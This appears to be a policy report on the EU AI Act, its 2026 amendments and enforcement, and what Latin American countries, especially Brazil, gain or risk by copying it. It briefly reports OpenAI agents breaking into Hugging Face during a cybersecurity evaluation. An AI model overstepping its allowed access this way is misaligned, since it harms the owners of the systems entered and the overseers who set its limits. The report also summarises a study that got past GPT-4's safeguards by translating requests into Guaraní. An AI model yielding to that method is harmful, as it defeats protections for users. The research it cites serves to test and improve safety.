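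Providers make the first decision about risk. Even for a use listed in Annex III, a provider may exempt its system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that uses it must register the system and write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but shortened the entry.

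### Inside a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 cover a system's design and documentation. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures it has set in advance. It must also check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs automatically, and give deployers usable instructions. People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output, and stop it.

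The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention on request, but the AI Act requires controls to be in place before a system is sold, so that whoever runs it can intervene without waiting for a complaint. Oversight also depends on the deployer, which must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A well-designed stop button achieves little if the employee responsible for it has too little time to review each case, for example because they must approve 400 applications by the end of the day.

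Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must complete an impact assessment that describes how they will use it, who it could affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if it occurs. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, which the GDPR does not generally require for its impact assessments.

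The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. The Commission is also taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A country that already requires data protection impact assessments could probably adopt this duty more easily than most of the other duties.

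### Reporting serious incidents

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse information about how their high-risk systems perform after sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Article 3, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

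The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents relies on other EU reporting laws. activeMind.legal's *Article 73* reproduces an exception under which the Act requires medical device providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device rules. If a country copied the exception but had no similar device rules, providers would not have to report those deaths and injuries.

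The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before then. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025).

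### Few systems need an outside audit

In seven of the eight areas covered by Annex III, providers assess their own systems without an outside auditor, called a notified body, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and attaches the CE mark found on many European products. This applies to companies selling software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

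Biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition, are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either check the system itself or hire a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, and it has no official substitute to follow, it must use a notified body. Outside audits of biometric systems could therefore become rarer once CEN and CENELEC finish the standards. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

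AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own law. A medical device, for example, may already need assessment by a notified body, which then also examines the AI. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to get an outside assessment if the product law allows another route.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Authorities can also investigate a system after it is on the market. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appoint independent auditors when monitoring the systems it supervises. Authorities can choose whether to use these powers, whereas a company knows in advance that it will face a mandatory audit.

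The Act also requires only a small group of developers to red-team their models. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of systemic-risk models must carry out and document adversarial testing. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Red-teaming would be a sensible way to check this, but the article does not require it.

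A faithful copy of the Act would therefore require less auditing and red-teaming than people often assume. A Latin American bill that required either for every high-risk system would go further than the Act.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give companies that build on a model the information they need. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these duties apply from 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

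The duties for models and for high-risk systems support each other. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot properly describe the tool's accuracy or weaknesses without information from the model's developer. A country that copied only the high-risk rules would leave local companies responsible for risks in foreign models without helping them find out what those risks are. Contracts could require developers to share some of this information, but a small customer has little bargaining power.

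The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two ways a model can become a systemic-risk model. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model on other evidence, such as its number of users.

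A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

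The threshold would be easy to copy because it is a single number. Checking whether a model exceeds it is harder, since a regulator may have to rely on the developer's own account of how much computing power it used. The threshold is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a capable model with less computing power. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and lets a provider argue that its model is an exception.

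### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

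The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for systemic-risk models. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to write a framework stating how much risk they will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. This commitment is the nearest thing to a general outside audit of advanced models, and it is voluntary.

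The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance. Under the rule reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers may rely on a code until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission by other means that they comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A legislature that copied Article 55 without the Code, and without an agency able to write its own, would enact a list of aims with few instructions for meeting them.

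### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

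Since February 2025, the AI Act had required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. The EU has since amended the Act, and organisations now have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, is therefore slightly too generous in concluding that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

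Several other changes reduce the burden on companies:

- Machinery has moved to its own product law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent AI requirements.
- The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already offer enough protection to replace some of the AI Act's duties.
- Small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, can use simplified technical documentation.
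- Guidance with a voluntary template will replace the compulsory template for monitoring plans.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and make a company's promises legally binding. This moves some of the burden from national authorities to Brussels, an option that a single country copying the Act would not have.

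As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and its transparency rules apply. The transparency rules include telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they started in August as planned, although providers of existing systems had until 2 December to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so a country that copied them now would adopt rules that the EU has not tested in practice.

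### What the AI Office has enforced

The AI Office could not enforce the model duties during their first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36.

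The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

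Safety incidents soon tested the new powers. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

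By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission appears not to have fined a model provider or restricted a model so far. It may also have to decide whether the Act covers a break-in during an internal test. That could be difficult, because Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

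In an open letter to EU leaders, some civil society groups and researchers argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

National authorities are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing.

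## What a country gains or risks by copying the AI Act

The EU does not reward other countries for copying the AI Act, which has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decision. A Chilean company that sells hiring software in Spain must meet all the Act's requirements and complete the same European paperwork even if Chile has an identical law.

A domestic copy of the AI Act could make exporting to the EU slightly easier for a Chilean company, because it would already have most of the required documents and could hire local lawyers who knew the rules. But companies that sell only in Chile would bear the same costs without the export benefit.

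### What Europe offers instead

The nearest substitute for adequacy would be a mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts test results and certificates from approved bodies in the other's territory. Article 39 of the AI Act lets testing bodies in countries with such an agreement do the work of European notified bodies. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with the United States, Japan and a few other countries, but none in Latin America. Brazil would gain little from one, because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. Brazil also would not need a similar law, since its testers would check products against European rules.

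The EU's trade agreements don't fill the gap. Its agreement with Mercosur, the bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). In the text published by the Government of Brazil, the chapter on technical barriers covers standards and conformity assessment that may affect trade in goods, so it could matter for a medical device that contains AI, but probably not for hiring software supplied online.

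The agreement's e-commerce section prohibits customs duties on electronic transmissions and some requirements for prior authorisation, as Chambers and Partners' *EU-Mercosur Agreement on Trade in Services* explains. The limit on prior authorisation probably wouldn't prevent a country from passing an AI law that requires checks before sale, because such clauses usually target rules that single out a service for being online, whereas an AI law would regulate a hiring tool for what it does. EUbusiness describes the e-commerce rules as general rules meant to remove unjustified barriers and protect consumers.

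The Mercosur agreement may not last in its present form. The European Parliament opposed it and the EU's Court of Justice must now consider it, according to CEPS's *The provisional application of the EU-Mercosur agreement matters… despite the legal uncertainty* (2026). The court's opinion could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). Poland has also brought a case, but in September the court's vice-president refused to suspend the agreement in the meantime.

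Chile's updated trade agreement with the EU took effect in February 2025, and Mexico finished negotiating one in January 2025. Neither agreement makes access to the European market depend on AI legislation. Chile's does include a digital chapter that restricts demands for a company's source code. That could affect how a Chilean AI law gave inspectors access to a system, although the exceptions for regulators are probably broad enough to allow inspections.

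The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind Convention 108, offers countries membership of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Saverino and colleagues call it the first legally binding international instrument in the field. States that join must manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their rights, and a way to complain. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks in another way.

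Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Uruguay signed it in 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Joining may bring some of the international standing that Convention 108 brought, but it does not open any market. Countries can also join without copying the AI Act, because the convention has no list of high-risk systems and does not require conformity assessments.

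The OECD gives countries even less reason to follow the EU in particular. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members, and Saverino and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil and Peru as candidates in 2025. The OECD compares candidates' laws and policies with its own standards, including the AI principles it adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. These principles are not binding, and all three candidates had already endorsed them in 2019.

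Saverino and colleagues note that countries often align with EU standards to ease trade, attract investment or gain legitimacy. The trade motive is weak for the AI Act. Saverino and colleagues expect the Act to spread more through imitation than through its direct legal force. This fits Schwartz's explanation that countries borrowed EU data protection law because it was a good text that was ready to use.

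### Costs at home

At a panel in Washington reported by IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, the Argentine lawyer Mariano Peruzzotti argued that the EU can impose strict rules because its digital market is so large, whereas Latin America has to compete for investment. He gave no figures, and the argument depends on the kind of investment. A company choosing where to build a data centre is likely to care more about electricity and taxes than about a law like the AI Act, which places most of its duties on those who supply or use AI systems. The argument is more persuasive for a developer deciding whether to launch a new product in a country of five million people.

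Another panellist, Javeria Sepulveda of the Chilean firm Bitlaw, was more concerned about institutions. She said that imposing heavy duties before regulators are ready could shut companies out, and that people who already fear state surveillance may not welcome government monitoring of AI. She preferred to take selected principles, such as risk classes and transparency, and scale them to local conditions. Diego Alvarez, who works in Ecuador, thought that countries with data protection laws written after the GDPR had a better starting point than those with older laws.

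In *AI Governance in Latin America*, Pomares considers the European framework less relevant to Latin America because the region is more likely to use AI and build applications than to create its own foundation models. This is a good reason to give low priority to rules for model developers, but a weaker reason to reject the rules for high-risk systems, because banks, employers and police forces still make decisions with AI in a country that mainly uses it.

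A copy can also become outdated quickly. A country that had copied the Act's original timetable would now be imposing the duties on high-risk AI systems more than a year before Europe does.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States has given governments a reason not to copy European technology law. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. That August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

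Brazil is the main test of how far these threats go. In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to act against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) explains that a practice can be unreasonable without violating US rights under international law. A Brazilian AI law could therefore lead to tariffs even if it complied with every trade treaty.

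The investigation covered ethanol, deforestation and corruption as well as digital trade. On digital trade, USTR complained about court orders to social media companies, platforms' liability for users' posts, limits on sending personal data abroad, and Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. USTR did not mention the AI bill then before Brazil's Congress.

USTR narrowed its digital complaints in its June 2026 findings. According to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), it found grounds for action over the court orders and Pix, but made no finding for the time being on data transfers or the Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling.

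On 15 July, the USTR announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). It was due to start a week later, according to Ward's *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products* (2026). The United States exempted coffee, beef and some orange products. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs of 50% because the administration had no authority to impose them under emergency powers (Xinhua, *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil*, 2026), and the new tariff rests on a different law.

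American technology companies had tried to get the US government to take up Brazil's AI bill. In October 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group funded by companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, gave the government a list of complaints about Brazil. *A report shows that Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's interests* (Viana, 2025) reports that CCIA considered the bill's reporting duties excessive and its definitions of risk unclear, and opposed making developers pay for Brazilian content used in training. In July 2026 CCIA again listed "burdensome AI regulation" among Brazil's trade barriers, while acknowledging that USTR's findings had not covered it (CCIA, 2026).

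Some members of the US Congress object to the copying of European law itself. In a letter published with Rep. Adrian Smith's *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations* (2026), they complained that a Brazilian bill on digital competition would "intentionally replicate" the EU's Digital Markets Act. The bill also appears in USTR's annual report on trade barriers, according to The Rio Times (2026). A bill modelled on the AI Act could draw the same complaint.

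The United States has also obtained promises through trade agreements. In November 2025 it announced frameworks with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Argentina, which signed its full agreement in February 2026, promised to recognise the United States as an adequate destination for personal data and not to discriminate against American digital services. CCIA had wanted Brazil to give American privacy protections the same recognition. Recognising the United States may count against Argentina when the European Commission reviews its adequacy, because the Commission also considers where data can be sent next.

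Announcing its 2026 trade barriers report, USTR (2026) presented the commitments in these agreements as removing long-standing obstacles to American exports. St. Louis (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, argues that Trump used tariff threats to bully countries into them. The digital promises announced in 2025 mainly concern data flows, taxes and discrimination, and do not forbid AI laws. Washington could still try to use a non-discrimination promise against an AI law, especially one whose strictest duties applied only to the largest model developers, most of which are American or Chinese.

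### What the pressure has changed

The lobbying and the tariff are well documented, but neither the companies' submissions nor USTR's decisions show that Brazilian legislators changed a clause of the AI bill in response. The Senate softened the bill before approving it in December 2024, seven months before the investigation began, so the tariff cannot explain those changes. CCIA's complaint came two months before the vote and could have contributed. But companies in the region had their own objections, and Pomares describes strong private-sector resistance to the European approach on the grounds that it could hinder innovation.

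American pressure did not stop Brazil from moving closer to Europe on data protection. Brazil and the EU completed their mutual adequacy decisions in January 2026, halfway through the Section 301 investigation, although USTR had complained about Brazil's limits on data transfers. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) rejected the legal basis of the case, arguing that the United States may not impose tariffs merely because it disagrees with another country's policies, and that a neutral law does not become discriminatory because the most visible companies in a sector are American. Brazil would need the same defence for an AI law, and that defence did not prevent the July tariff.

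The tariff may still affect AI bills that have not yet passed. It falls on exporters of goods, who have little stake in AI rules but good reason to ask their government not to provoke Washington. Such lobbying would reverse Bradford's mechanism, in which exporters press for European rules. This is plausible but only an inference, and the exemptions for coffee and beef weaken it because they spared two of Brazil's most influential export industries.

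Smaller countries probably have less room than Brazil to resist US pressure. Brazil could offer companies what the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called a market of "over 210 million consumers", and its trade is spread across several large partners. A Central American country that sells much of its output to the United States would take a greater risk by passing an AI law that the US government disliked, even without a direct threat.

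### Whether companies will apply the Act worldwide

Latin Americans could benefit from the AI Act without a local law if companies followed it everywhere. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined this possibility in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the Act was still a proposal. They adapted Bradford's account into five conditions concerning the market, the strictness of the rules, the EU's ability to enforce them, the willingness of companies and customers to leave, and the cost of making separate versions. They concluded that companies would probably apply parts of the Act worldwide, and that large American technology companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to do so.

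The cost of making a separate version for Europe depends largely on how early in development a company has to split its product. If a rule affects the training data or the underlying model, the company must split early and pay for much of the work twice. If the rule only requires a notice or a filter, the company can add it at the end for European users only.

The table applies the five conditions to two products as things stood in late 2026.

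| Condition | Most capable general-purpose models | Hiring software from a multinational |
|---|---|---|
| A large market with few suppliers | Met | Partly met, as there are many suppliers |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Mostly met, though California has some similar rules | Met on paper, but only from December 2027 |
| Ability to enforce | Partly met: large fines, but a small evaluation team | Doubtful, as many national authorities are not ready |
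| Companies and customers that stay | Mostly met, though some developers have withheld products | Uncertain, as employers could return to simpler tools |
| High cost of separate versions | Met for training and testing, but not for notices and filters | Partly met: shared documents, but settings can differ by country |

The EU has no authority over a credit-scoring system that a Peruvian bank builds for its Peruvian customers. Companies are therefore least likely to follow the AI Act voluntarily when they develop and use a system within one Latin American country, so a national law would make the most difference for such systems.

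In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU's wider policy on AI would be weakened if the AI Act became the world's model. The Act relies on product-safety methods, which they consider poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights and democracy. Countries that copied its technical approach could also end up with its limited protection of those values.

A Latin American legislature that copied the Act closely would add little to the remedies people already have through habeas data. A country can avoid this by enacting the Act's duties for companies while keeping or extending its own rights to an explanation, correction or human review. If it joined the Council of Europe's convention, it would also have to provide remedies, whatever it did about product safety.

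### Global tests and regional protections

Developers of the most capable models generally test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and publish one report for all countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow written safety frameworks that apply to their models wherever people use them. A user in Bogotá therefore gets much of the same benefit from these tests as a user in Berlin.

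But these tests are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The three companies published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the AI Act's duties for AI models took effect. The EU's Code of Practice partly turned what companies already did into formal commitments, and a California law passed in 2025 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The AI Act may matter more in the future if companies under competitive pressure want to shorten their tests and European law stops them.

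Companies vary their products by region much more readily. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora that December but didn't offer it in the EU until early 2025. In such cases, Latin Americans get the product without additional protection. These cases don't isolate the effect of the AI Act, since Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about the use of personal data under the GDPR.

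Protections can differ by country too. Meta gave Brazilians a simpler way to object to AI training only after the ANPD intervened. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the social network X said it would block requests for such images where they were illegal. Both measures come at the end of development, and Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning suggests that separate versions for different countries are cheap to make at that stage. Whether Latin Americans receive such protections therefore probably depends on local law.

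The AI Office can demand information from companies and evaluate their models, but a Chilean or Colombian authority has no equivalent powers. Even where a company's tests are global, the authority can only read what the company publishes and ask for the rest. A data protection law may help when personal data is involved, but it is a poor basis for asking whether a model could assist a cyberattack.

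A local authority might also want different tests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Requests in Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay, got past the model's safeguards about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the same requests in English. Newer models may do better, but Paraguay has a strong reason to check their safety in Guaraní, while a European regulator has little. At present, Paraguay would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or pay for the tests itself.

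## The AI laws and bills Latin America has produced so far

Where companies do not apply the AI Act voluntarily, Latin Americans depend on local law. Only Peru and El Salvador are known to have general AI laws in force. Brazil and Chile have detailed bills that borrow from the AI Act, but neither bill appears to have passed by December 2026.

### 193 initiatives, few laws

The widest regional count comes from Niubox, a technology regulation consultancy. In *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025) found 193 legislative initiatives introduced in 13 countries between 1 January 2021 and 15 September 2025. They searched official sources with help from local experts and left out at least 29 shelved initiatives. Argentina (49) and Mexico (48) account for half the total, followed by Peru (34), Brazil (21), Chile (14) and Colombia (13).

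Most of these initiatives are very different from the AI Act. The largest group, with 40 initiatives, deals with crimes such as sexual deepfakes and impersonation. Only 37 propose a general legal framework, and many of those draw directly on the AI Act. The rest cover subjects such as education, consumer protection and new public bodies.

Few initiatives became law, though Niubox's figures are inconsistent. Its tally by status lists nine laws in force and one awaiting promulgation, but its text names only five, one from El Salvador and four from Peru. One of the Peruvian laws, a framework on digital trust, dates from 2020, before the period the count covers. The text also omits a Brazilian law of April 2025 that increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* (Smart,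 2025), a separate study, includes that law. Even if nine is right, fewer than 5% of the initiatives became law. Only two of the laws Niubox names deal with AI in general.

Smart counted 77 initiatives in 11 countries up to January 2025, using a keyword search of legislative databases. The two totals cover different countries and periods, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues do report a peak in the second half of 2024, which they link to the adoption of the AI Act. The timing is consistent with that link, but generative AI was also spreading quickly, and concern about deepfakes could have prompted bills without a European model.

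### The jurists' draft in Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the region's most developed attempt at a law like the AI Act. In February 2022 the Senate formed a commission of jurists to write a draft. Covington & Burling's *Brazil’s Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023) reports that the commission studied how OECD countries regulated AI or planned to, then presented its draft in December 2022 with a report of more than 900 pages. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as a bill in May 2023. A law firm's memo, *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes it as "largely inspired by European legislation".

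The jurists were working when the AI Act was still a proposal, published by the European Commission in 2021. That proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities, as does the Brazilian bill. The EU extended its ban to companies before adopting the Act, but Brazil's Senate kept the narrower version.

The jurists also gave individuals rights that the 2021 proposal lacked. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the bill as introduced, included rights to an explanation, to contest decisions that significantly affected a person, to human participation in decisions, and to the correction of discriminatory bias. It also made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so an injured person would not have had to prove fault.

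### What the Senate softened

The first serious attempt to weaken the bill failed. In December 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a text without the chapters on rights and governance or the algorithmic impact assessments. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, called this a setback because impact assessment is the foundation of any risk-based approach. The Senate instead worked from the text of Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur. His report went through seven versions, according to DataGuidance.

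Gomes made several concessions in the final two weeks. On 28 November 2024 he removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. This account comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had contributed to the jurists' draft and opposed weakening the bill.

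In early December Gomes took the AI used by internet applications, such as social media algorithms, off the high-risk list. His official report, *Complementação de Voto*, explains that the earlier wording was too generic and that the law must never restrict freedom of expression. The change brought the list closer to the AI Act, which does not treat social media recommendations as high-risk either. But the EU regulates those recommendations through another law, the Digital Services Act. Mendes and Kira had warned that Brazil had no equivalent, so the Senate's change left a regulatory gap that the EU does not have.

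The preliminary assessment, in which a company works out how risky its system is, became recommended rather than mandatory. Gomes justified the change as necessary to respect and encourage economic freedom. According to DataGuidance, the assessment is still mandatory for generative and general-purpose systems. Companies with other systems must still obey the high-risk rules if those apply, but nobody can require them to check beforehand whether they do. Brazil had made a similar choice about impact reports in its data protection law.

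Gomes refused some of the senators' other requests. He kept the high-risk list open, so regulators can add new uses, because a closed list would soon be outdated and give unlisted sectors an unfair advantage. In exchange, regulators must give reasons for each addition. He also rejected amendments that would have limited the duties for general-purpose AI to high-risk systems.

Gomes had also wanted regulators to consider risks to the democratic process and to the integrity of information when adding uses to the list. The version the committee approved on 5 December no longer included these risks, according to Zanatta and Rielli. The committee also dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. It added an article under which only a separate law may regulate the use of AI to moderate or recommend online content.

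Credit scoring also disappeared from the high-risk list at some point between the 2023 bill and the final text, though some lending decisions may still count as access to an essential private service. Banks had a clear interest in this change, and Gomes named their federation, Febraban, among the bill's supporters when he presented his report. That doesn't prove the banks caused the change. Still, credit scoring was one of the reasons President Bolsonaro gave in 2019 for vetoing human review of automated decisions.

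The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the committee had received almost 200 amendments and had voted after the parties reached a deal. Senators were still submitting amendments on the day of the final vote, and the Senado Federal's official record lists amendment number 244 on that date.

### The Senate text and the AI Act

The Senate text covers AI in all sectors and divides responsibility among developers, distributors and "applicators", the companies or public bodies that use a system. It exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Its definition of AI is about as wide as the EU's. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Campos Thomaz, describes it as covering virtually any software.

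The bill's bans overlap with the AI Act's, but each text prohibits some things the other doesn't. Like the Act, the bill prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. It also bans autonomous weapons, which the Act doesn't cover because it excludes military uses. The Senate approved a ban on AI for producing child sexual abuse material almost two years before the EU's own ban began to apply. Unlike the Act, the bill doesn't ban collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, and it treats emotion recognition as high-risk, whereas the EU forbids it at work and school.

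Brazil would also let the police use live facial recognition in more cases than the AI Act does. The Act lets them search for suspects only in cases of listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In Brazil they could use it to catch people in the act of crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, to recapture escaped defendants and to carry out arrest warrants. Mendes and Kira report that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black, so these exceptions are likely to matter in practice.

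Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, reads the list of bans as allowing new bans but not the removal of existing ones. The EU, in contrast, had to amend the AI Act to add its two new bans in 2026.

The Senate replaced the AI Act's two routes to high-risk status with a single list of twelve uses. Some of these, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, are in areas that the Act's Annex III also covers. The list also includes autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, although the EU regulates such products mainly through product-safety laws. Including them is sensible for a country without the European system of product law. Separate duties for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which the bill defines by a model's possible effects on fundamental rights rather than by the computing power used to train it.

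The bill departs most clearly from the AI Act on individual rights. It would give everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and to protection against unlawful discrimination. For high-risk systems, people could also demand an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The right to human review would restore the guarantee that Bolsonaro removed from the data protection law in 2019. The AI Act has a right to an explanation but no general right to human review.

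These rights have limits. Companies can withhold trade secrets from an explanation, and human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, a comparison of proposals in six countries, describes an exception for cases where human intervention is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A lender that handles a million applications a month might claim this exception, but it would have to show that it qualifies and offer another effective way to re-examine the decision.

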